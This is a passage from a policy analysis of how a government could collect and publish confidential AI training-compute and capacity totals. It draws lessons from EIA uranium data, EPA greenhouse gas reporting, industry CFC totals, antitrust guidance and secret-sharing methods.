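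EIA pointed users to other sources, including private data companies. NASEO replied that states couldn't rebuild the series themselves. Only about a third of distributors send their reports directly to states, federal law doesn't require suppliers to, and state tax records leave out fuel for farms and backup generators. Similarly, outside researchers could go on estimating AI compute, but only a government can require every developer to report it.

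### Publishing without the tests

EIA publishes statistics from its other petroleum surveys, including those behind its weekly report, without checking whether the statistics reveal a firm's figures. EIA's *Petroleum Supply Reporting System* (2026) warns that some statistics may come from fewer than three respondents, or from a group dominated by one or two firms, so "a knowledgeable person" may be able to estimate a specific respondent's answer.

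EIA still keeps most of the individual filings confidential, but it doesn't alter or withhold totals to protect them. It can publish the totals unaltered because these surveys carry the weaker of its two confidentiality pledges. Under CIPSEA, the law behind the stronger pledge, the same policy could be illegal whenever a total amounted to a single firm's answer.

Companies still report under these terms. All of the roughly 200 facilities in EIA's monthly survey of biofuel producers usually respond. A similar survey by the Agriculture Department's statistics service covers at least 90 percent of capacity. EIA attributes much of the difference to its power to require answers and to fine firms that refuse or file false reports. So an agency can drop the tests without losing its respondents, at least in an old and heavily regulated industry whose traders depend on the figures. It is much less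 certain that AI developers would accept these terms as readily.

### Asking firms to waive protection

In its strongest pledge, EIA promises not to release a firm's answers in identifiable form "without your consent", so a firm could waive this protection. EIA doesn't appear to have used waivers so that it could publish the uranium series. Instead, it asked producers for their views and then changed the rules for all of them, including the one that objected.

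A waiver from one company is sometimes enough to let an agency publish a total. Suppose p had been 20 in the first quarter of 2026, so that the uranium total failed the test. If Energy Fuels had agreed to let EIA publish its output, EIA would only have had to protect the other five owners, which together produced 250,671 pounds. The three smallest produced 60 percent as much as enCore, the largest of the five, which is well above the 20 percent required. EIA could then have published both Energy Fuels' figure and the national total.

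In the last quarter of 2022, a waiver from Energy Fuels alone would have left Cameco and Strata more exposed. Once Energy Fuels' output was public, each of the other two could have subtracted that figure and its own from the total to get the other's output. EIA would have needed consent from all three companies.

Asking for a waiver also gives the largest firm a veto. If it refuses, the public loses the industry total, and the agency can't fairly pressure the firm because the waiver would no longer be voluntary. A large firm might still agree if most of its figure were already known. OpenAI publishes the electrical power of its data centers, so a waiver on computing capacity would reveal less new information than one on training compute.

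### An order of choices for AI compute

An agency should first try the responses that lose the least information and are easy to reverse. If Epoch AI's estimates are about right, a national total of computing capacity would pass the disclosure test, so the agency would need none of these responses to publish it. The agency should still publish its plan before the first survey, because if it waited until a total failed, every developer would know which options would help or hurt it.

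| Order | Response | Cost to firms | Cost to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Merge categories | Rivals still see the total | No breakdown by region or use |
| 2 | Ask the largest firm for a waiver | That firm's figure becomes public, and others may lose cover | None if it agrees |
| 3 | Round the total | Rivals can make a rough estimate | Small changes disappear |
| 4 | Withhold the total for now | Little | A gap, probably when one firm is pulling ahead |
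| 5 | Publish future totals without the tests | Rivals may estimate the leader's figure closely | None, unless firms resist |
| 6 | Make future filings public | Every firm's figure becomes public | None, unless firms resist |
| 7 | End the survey | None, and they save the work | The whole series |

In the invented industry described earlier, five firms have 80, 12, 5, 2 and 1 units, and the total of 100 fails the test when p is 15. There is no breakdown to merge, so the agency asks the leader for a waiver. If the leader agrees, the agency can publish the leader's 80 units and a total of 20 for the others, because the two smallest firms together have 25% as much as the second-largest, which is above the 15% required. If the leader refuses, the agency moves on to rounding.

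Rounding should work better for AI than it did for uranium because AI capacity is growing so fast. Suppose an agency rounded the five developers' estimated total of 6.127 million H100-equivalents to the nearest 2 million and published 6 million. If the true total then quadrupled, the agency would publish 24 million. Readers could work out that capacity had grown between 3.3-fold and fivefold, which is enough to tell a boom from a slowdown. But the agency would have to test the rounded figure for disclosure risk too, because rounding 6.127 million to 6 million barely changes a rival's best guess and mostly just makes the rival less sure of it.

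Withholding figures would do more harm in AI than it did in uranium. The withheld uranium quarters covered only a few thousand pounds in an industry that had nearly stopped. A year's gap in AI data could hide a fourfold rise, and rapid growth would also make the gap easier for rivals to fill. If an agency published training compute for the year and for all but two consecutive quarters, readers could work out the sum of the missing two, as they can for uranium (5,358 pounds). If compute was quadrupling each year at a steady rate, the earlier quarter would be about 41 percent of that sum and the later one 59 percent. The agency would do better to publish only annual figures.

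Steps 5 and 6 should wait until a total has failed the tests for two or three years with no sign of recovery. Both require new terms for future filings, with notice and a chance to object, and neither should disclose figures that developers filed under an earlier promise of confidentiality. Publishing totals without the tests is the milder change because it keeps the filings confidential and hurts mainly the largest firm. In a survey of two or three firms, however, the two steps would differ little in practice.

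### Should the figures be confidential at all?

There is a good argument for making the figures public from the start and skipping most of this. Legislators have used training compute to decide which developers must follow special rules, and the public has an interest in knowing which developers are above the threshold and by how much. Confidentiality can also hide the figures when the public most needs them, since a citizen worried about one developer pulling ahead might see only a blank.

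EIA publishes each refinery's capacity by name and treats companies' reports of their oil imports as public, but it keeps confidential most of what refineries report about their monthly operations. The same division for AI would make each developer's computing capacity public and keep its training compute confidential.

The counterargument is that firms would answer less candidly or fight the collection. Evidence on response rates gives this only limited support. In June 2004, EIA's telephone interviewers began reading gas stations a new pledge of stronger confidentiality. The response rate fell that week from about 98 percent to 88 percent, then recovered a week later. The rate for a similar diesel survey didn't change. The longer calls may have annoyed people, so the drop is poor evidence that promises of confidentiality deter firms, but it does suggest that such a promise wasn't what had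 kept the stations answering. EIA also credits mandatory reporting for the response to the biofuel survey.

But a firm that returns its form on time can still report whichever number suits it best. This risk is greater for training compute than for gasoline prices or pounds of uranium, because different counting rules can double the figure for one model. If the filing were public, a developer might count broadly to impress investors or narrowly to seem efficient. Capacity is easier to check, so making capacity filings public would reduce their accuracy less.

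The uranium precedent is also weaker than it looks. Most of the producers EIA interviewed accepted publication because their figures were already public, and the private company whose figures weren't public objected. Most frontier developers are in that company's position, since their training compute figures aren't public. They could also afford to challenge a public filing rule in court, and the cryptocurrency miners' lawsuit shows that litigation can end an entire EIA data collection.

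For now, it is probably better to publish each company's capacity, if the law allows it, but only the total for training compute. An agency that keeps filings confidential at first can make new ones public later, as EIA did, but it can't make developers' training compute figures secret again once it has published them.

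## Who should do the aggregating, and whether the series lasts

Publishing only a total for training compute requires adding up the developers' separate figures. A statistical agency could do this, as EIA does for uranium and petroleum. A government could instead give the job to a regulator, or leave it to an industry body that hires an accountant. A fourth option is a joint computation, in which the firms' computers work out the total without anyone seeing another firm's figure.

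| Aggregator | Access to figures | Firms' trust | Checking | Main threat to the series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical agency | Good if the survey is mandatory | Fairly high if the law bars other uses | Against other records, such as utility data | Budget cuts, lawsuits, too few firms |
| Regulator | Good | Low, because it can use filings against them | Strongest | A change of policy |
| Industry body with an accountant | Only from firms that join | High, because they choose the accountant | Only what members agree to | A large member leaves |
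| Joint computation | Only from firms that take part | Firms need not trust anyone with their figure | Very weak | A large participant leaves |

### The fate of the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program

A regulator can force firms to report, tell them how to calculate their figures and question any that look wrong. EPA does all three in its Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program, and it wrote its aggregation criteria for the confidential data this program collects. About 8,200 facilities, suppliers and carbon dioxide injection sites report each year, according to EPA's *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026). When EPA finds a possible error, the firm must explain the number or submit a corrected report. The program covers 85 to 90 percent of US emissions, according to the Environmental Data and Governance Initiative's *Trends and Accountability in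 EPA Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program Data* (2026).

In September 2025 EPA proposed to end most of its greenhouse gas reporting program. The proposal would permanently end reporting for firms in 46 of the 47 categories, starting with their 2025 emissions. In the remaining category, oil and gas, EPA proposed to drop local gas distributors and suspend reporting for everyone else until 2034. *EPA Delays Greenhouse Gas Reporting Requirement* (Chemnick 2026) explains that oil and gas was treated differently because Congress had required its reporting in 2022, though Congress later put that requirement on hold until 2034. The part of the program that Congress had ordered was therefore somewhat harder to end than the part EPA had created under its general powers, but Congress could still suspend it.

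More than a year later, EPA has neither ended the program nor made anyone file a report for 2025. It received over 50,000 comments on the proposal. In February 2026 it moved the deadline for 2025 reports from March 31 to October 30, saying it expected to settle the program's future by July. The National Association of Manufacturers had asked for a delay, according to its *EPA Pushes Back GHG Reporting Deadline as It Contemplates the Program’s Future*. Two environmental groups challenged the delay in court in April, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *Green Groups Challenge Trump EPA’s Efforts to Delay the Greenhouse Gas Reporting* (2026). EPA had not decided by the end of July, and in October EPA (2026) moved the deadline again, to March 10, 2027.

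EPA normally publishes the data seven or eight months after the deadline, so even if the program survives intact, the 2025 figures will probably not appear until October or November 2027, a year late. Researchers can tolerate the delay because emissions change slowly. But if training compute quadruples every year, the latest year's total is three times that of all earlier years combined, and a one-year delay would hide most of the computation the industry had ever done.

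EPA also did not publish the 2024 emissions data that firms had already reported, which it would normally have released in the fall of 2025, according to the Environmental Integrity Project's *EIP Releases 2024 Industrial Greenhouse Gas Data After Trump Halts Reporting Program*. The group got the filings through a freedom-of-information request and posted them itself. They show direct emissions of 2.69 billion metric tons, slightly less than in 2023, although the group's *2024 Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program Data* cautions that the new figures use updated values for the warming effect of methane and some other gases.

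The same thing had happened a few months earlier to the national emissions inventory, which combines these filings with other sources. EPA finished the inventory in 2025 but did not publish it or send it to the United Nations, the first time the United States had missed that treaty obligation, according to Chemnick (2025), in *Enviros Release Climate Emissions Data After EPA Refused*. The Environmental Defense Fund obtained the inventory through the same kind of request and put it online, according to the group's *EPA Releases U.S. Greenhouse Gas Inventory in Response to EDF FOIA Request*.

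Outsiders could obtain the 2024 filings because the Clean Air Act makes emissions data public, but an agency would withhold developers' filings on training compute as confidential. The inventory is the better comparison because it consists mostly of totals. A requester might well obtain a finished compute total that an agency had declined to publish. But the Freedom of Information Act covers only records that exist, so an agency that collected the filings and never added them up would have no total to release. A law creating the series should therefore set a deadline for the total as well as for the filings.

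*Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America’s Greenhouse Gas Data* (Santarsiero, 2026) reports that many oil and gas firms urged EPA to keep the program, while pressing it to loosen a revised rule on how they calculate methane emissions. One consultant had predicted that some firms' reported methane would rise four- to tenfold under the revised rule, but another later put the increase at roughly 16 percent. AI developers could likewise support a compute series and still dispute what it counted, and they would dispute it more strongly if the agency writing the definitions could also regulate them.

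### The chemical makers' CFC totals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used widely in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In the 1970s scientists warned that CFCs were damaging the ozone layer, and atmospheric researchers needed to know how much the world was producing. The main producers were competitors, so they sent their figures to an accounting firm, Alexander Grant & Company, which published the totals.

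The Chemical Manufacturers Association's *1981 World Production and Sales of Fluorocarbons FC-11 and FC-12* (1982) covers production back to 1931 and lists 20 companies, one of which had stopped producing in 1977. The series continued after the association's program ended, and it lasted longer than most voluntary statistics do. A later industry body, AFEAS, published *Production, sales and atmospheric release of fluorocarbons through 1995*, and its table *Annual Global Fluorocarbon Production* also covers newer gases that replaced CFCs.

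These totals were not audited, although people sometimes describe them that way. The accountants wrote in their covering letter that they had "made no attempt to independently verify" the answers. They published a margin of error of about 1 percent on the totals since 1931, but they calculated it from the companies' own estimates of their probable error, and a company that deliberately gave a false figure is unlikely to have reported a large error.

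Researchers needed to know how much gas had escaped, rather than how much firms had made. Propellant leaves a spray can soon after someone buys it, while the gas in a sealed refrigerator may stay there for years. The producers therefore also reported sales by use. The Chemical Manufacturers Association's *1980 World Production and Sales of Fluorocarbons FC-11 and FC-12* (1981) describes how DuPont, itself one of the producers, used the published totals to calculate yearly releases. For 1980, DuPont estimated that the reporting companies had made 290 million kilograms of CFC-11 and that 248 million kilograms had escaped into the air that year. The gap matters even more when production is falling. In 2000, according to AFEAS figures, CFC-11 emissions were more than four times production because old foam and equipment were still leaking.

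Scientists also had instruments measuring CFCs in the atmosphere. The Chemical Manufacturers Association (1982) acknowledged that accurate release figures had become more important as those measurements accumulated. If the companies had badly understated their output, the air would eventually have contained more CFCs than the reported totals implied. AI has no equivalent check, because electricity use and chip sales can only give an upper limit on training compute, and no instrument can detect afterwards how many operations a developer performed.

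### Firms that stay out, and firms that leave

The CFC totals became less complete over time. Soviet and Eastern European producers did not take part, and the accountants had to estimate their output and that of a few firms in India and Argentina. The table shows the effect on CFC-12, in millions of pounds.

| | 1971 | 1976 | 1981 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participating companies | 753.0 | 905.5 | 774.5 |
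| Estimate for everyone else | 41.7 | 98.9 | 215.9 |
| Participants' share | 95% | 90% | 78% |

Although no large company had quit, coverage fell because the participants' output had shrunk and the accountants assumed that Soviet output was still growing. The Soviet Union had published figures for 1968 to 1975 showing that production grew 18 percent a year. The accountants extended that growth to 1981, added 15 percent for Eastern Europe and assumed that China made nothing.

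Between 1976 and 1981 the participants' output of CFC-12 fell by 14 percent, but the world total in the table fell by only 1 percent. Nearly all of the difference comes from the guessed growth rate, which nobody had observed since 1975. The estimates also changed sharply between editions. In the 1980 edition, the accountants averaged the participating companies' guesses and put the other countries' output of CFC-12 through 1980 at 789 million pounds. A year later, using the Soviet growth rate, they raised that to 1,164 million for the same period and cut their figure for CFC-11 by nearly half.

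An American industry body for AI would have the same problem with Chinese developers. If it covered only its members and other developers were growing faster, its total would understate the growth of AI compute, and the error would increase each year even if every member reported perfectly. The absence of even one American developer would also make the total unreliable. On Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, leaving out SpaceXAI would omit 10 percent of the five leading developers' capacity, and leaving out OpenAI would omit 28 percent.

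Two statistical programs in the chip industry lost large members around 2011, and one of them closed. Semiconductor International Capacity Statistics published how much chip-making capacity its members had and how much of it they were using. It lost its large Taiwanese members in 2011, including TSMC, the biggest contract chipmaker, and closed soon afterwards. World Semiconductor Trade Statistics, which compiles chip sales, lost Intel and AMD at around the same time but continued. Its series was easier to save because both companies publish their revenue, so statisticians could estimate most of what was missing. Outsiders know much less about how fully a factory is running. Similarly, an AI company's computing capacity is easier for outsiders to estimate than its training compute.

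A mandatory survey can also lose respondents, if they sue or refuse to answer. But a company can leave a voluntary program without giving a reason or paying a fine, and it can time its exit to avoid reporting an unfavorable year.

### The antitrust guideline that no longer protects anyone

Competitors that pool their figures, even through an accountant, also risk breaking antitrust law. If each developer can see how fast the others are expanding, they may all find it easier to hold back, without ever agreeing to. For many years US companies relied on a guideline that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had issued for health care in 1996, and that lawyers applied to other industries. The agencies said they would normally leave a survey of prices or wages alone if a third party ran it and:

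- the data were more than three months old,
- at least five firms contributed to each statistic,
- no firm made up more than 25 percent of a statistic, and
- nobody could identify a particular firm's figure from the results.

This was a safe harbor, so a survey that missed one of the conditions was not automatically illegal. But it is stricter than most of the tests that statistical agencies use. Five firms have an average share of 20 percent, so the 25 percent cap allows very little variation among them. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has 28 percent of the five developers' capacity and Google DeepMind 26 percent. Both estimates exceed the cap, so the total would fail this test, though it would comfortably pass EIA's. Adding small developers would only slightly reduce the largest firms' shares.

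The Justice Department withdrew the guideline in February 2023, calling it outdated and too permissive about sharing information, and the Federal Trade Commission followed in July. Later that year the department sued Agri Stats, which collects figures from meat processors and sells them reports, alleging that the reports helped the processors coordinate. Private aggregation is still legal in principle, but a lawyer can no longer offer a simple numerical test for it.

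An industry body could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. The body would have a reasonable case if it published an annual total, since the usual worry is about detailed reports that only competitors see. A mandatory government survey avoids most of the antitrust problem, because firms that answer it are obeying the law and have not agreed with one another to share anything.

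### Adding up figures that nobody sees

Firms can jointly compute their total without giving their figures to an accountant or an official. The simplest way is secret sharing, in which each firm splits its figure into random pieces that don't reveal the figure individually.

Suppose firms A, B and C have 7, 4 and 2 units. They agree to keep only the last two digits of every sum, so that 107 counts as 7. Firm A splits its 7 into three pieces. It picks two at random, 31 and 52, and sets the third to 24 so that the three add up to 107. It keeps 31 and sends 52 to B and 24 to C. The other two firms split their figures the same way.

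| | Held by A | Held by B | Held by C | Sum, last two digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's pieces | 31 | 52 | 24 | 7 |
| B's pieces | 85 | 40 | 79 | 4 |
| C's pieces | 16 | 63 | 23 | 2 |
| Subtotal, last two digits | 32 | 55 | 26 | 13 |

Each firm adds up the pieces it holds and announces only the subtotal. The subtotals add up to 113, which counts as 13, the correct total. All that B ever receives from A is the number 52, and A could have sent that piece whatever its real figure was. (Real systems use far larger numbers, so that the total never runs past the limit.)

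The Boston Women's Workforce Council, a partnership between the city and local employers, has used a similar method to measure the pay gap between men and women. Employers were reluctant to hand over their payroll data, which could have embarrassed them or been used in a lawsuit. Researchers at Boston University built a web page that added a random number to each figure an employer typed in. The university received the disguised figures, and the council received the random numbers in encrypted form. Subtracting the sum of the random numbers from the sum of the disguised figures revealed only the totals. In the 2016 round, 69 employers with about 112,600 workers took part, and women earned 77 cents for every dollar men earned.

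So ordinary companies can use the method, with lawyers involved and a deadline to meet. But Boston had advantages that the AI industry lacks. If one of 69 employers mistyped its payroll, the result would usually change very little. If OpenAI reported half its real capacity, the total for the five developers would fall by 14 percent, and nobody would have OpenAI's individual filing to question.

A firm can even gain an advantage by lying. Suppose Firm C enters 12 instead of 2, making the total 23. C subtracts its false 12 and correctly learns that A and B have 11 between them. A and B each subtract their own figure and get the wrong total for the other two firms. An accountant who saw all three filings might have asked C why its figure had jumped.

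Secret sharing also doesn't stop firms from inferring each other's figures from the total. If A had 8 units and C only 1, the firms would announce the same total of 13, and B could estimate A's figure at 9, which is only 12.5 percent too high. With p at 15, EIA would have withheld that total. More elaborate protocols can apply the p-percent rule to the hidden figures first and release the total only if it passes. The firms would then want to inspect the program, which could reveal the value of p that EIA keeps secret. An agency could avoid this by entering p as its own secret input.

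It is harder to make sure that developers submit accurate figures. An auditor could visit each developer and compare its figure with its training logs. The developer would then publish a cryptographic commitment, a kind of digital seal that reveals nothing about the figure but would expose any later change to it. The joint computation would accept only figures that matched the commitments. Each auditor would see only one company's figure, and nobody would see them all. With five or ten developers, the government could afford to audit every one. But this would bring back the trusted outsiders that the method was meant to avoid.

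### A government that also investigates

Frontier developers compete closely, and one part of the government may be surveying a developer while another part investigates it. The developer would not want its answers to reach the investigators, who might compare them with its other statements or use them to decide what to ask for next.

A regulator is a bad choice for such a company. Even if it promised not to use the statistics for enforcement, the same officials would probably handle both, and a later administration could drop the promise. An accountant is only a little safer, because a court can order an accounting firm to hand over a client's records. CIPSEA forbids the government to use a firm's answers to a statistical agency for anything but statistics, a protection that neither a regulator nor an accountant has. A joint computation protects the company further because no one holds a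 collection of filings that could be seized.

None of these arrangements protects the developer's own logs, which an investigator with a valid subpoena can demand directly, whatever the company has told a statistical agency. Confidentiality does keep the survey answers from making the developer's position worse, and that may be all the developer can reasonably ask.

A statistical agency working under CIPSEA seems the best choice for producing a national total. Given legal authority, it can require companies to answer, and it can check their answers against utility records or cloud providers' reports. For five developers, relying on a few officials who face prison for leaking is simpler than setting up a cryptographic protocol, and the officials can call a company whose figure looks odd. EIA already has experience with this kind of work, and its proposed data-center survey would reach some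 of the same companies. But EIA's job is to collect energy statistics, so Congress would probably have to authorize it, or another statistical agency, to ask about training runs.

The main weakness of using a statistical agency is that the series may not last. The agency belongs to the same government that let the greenhouse gas program stall, and no confidentiality law requires it to keep a survey going. Congress could require the series by statute, with a publication date, and fund it for several years at a time. It could also have the agency deposit each finished table with an outside archive before release, which would preserve past figures but not ensure that new ones are produced.

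Joint computation is more useful between countries. American developers are unlikely to send their figures to Beijing, or Chinese developers theirs to Washington, but several governments might each enter a national total and publish only the sum. At least three would have to take part, because with only two, each could subtract its own figure from the sum to get the other's.
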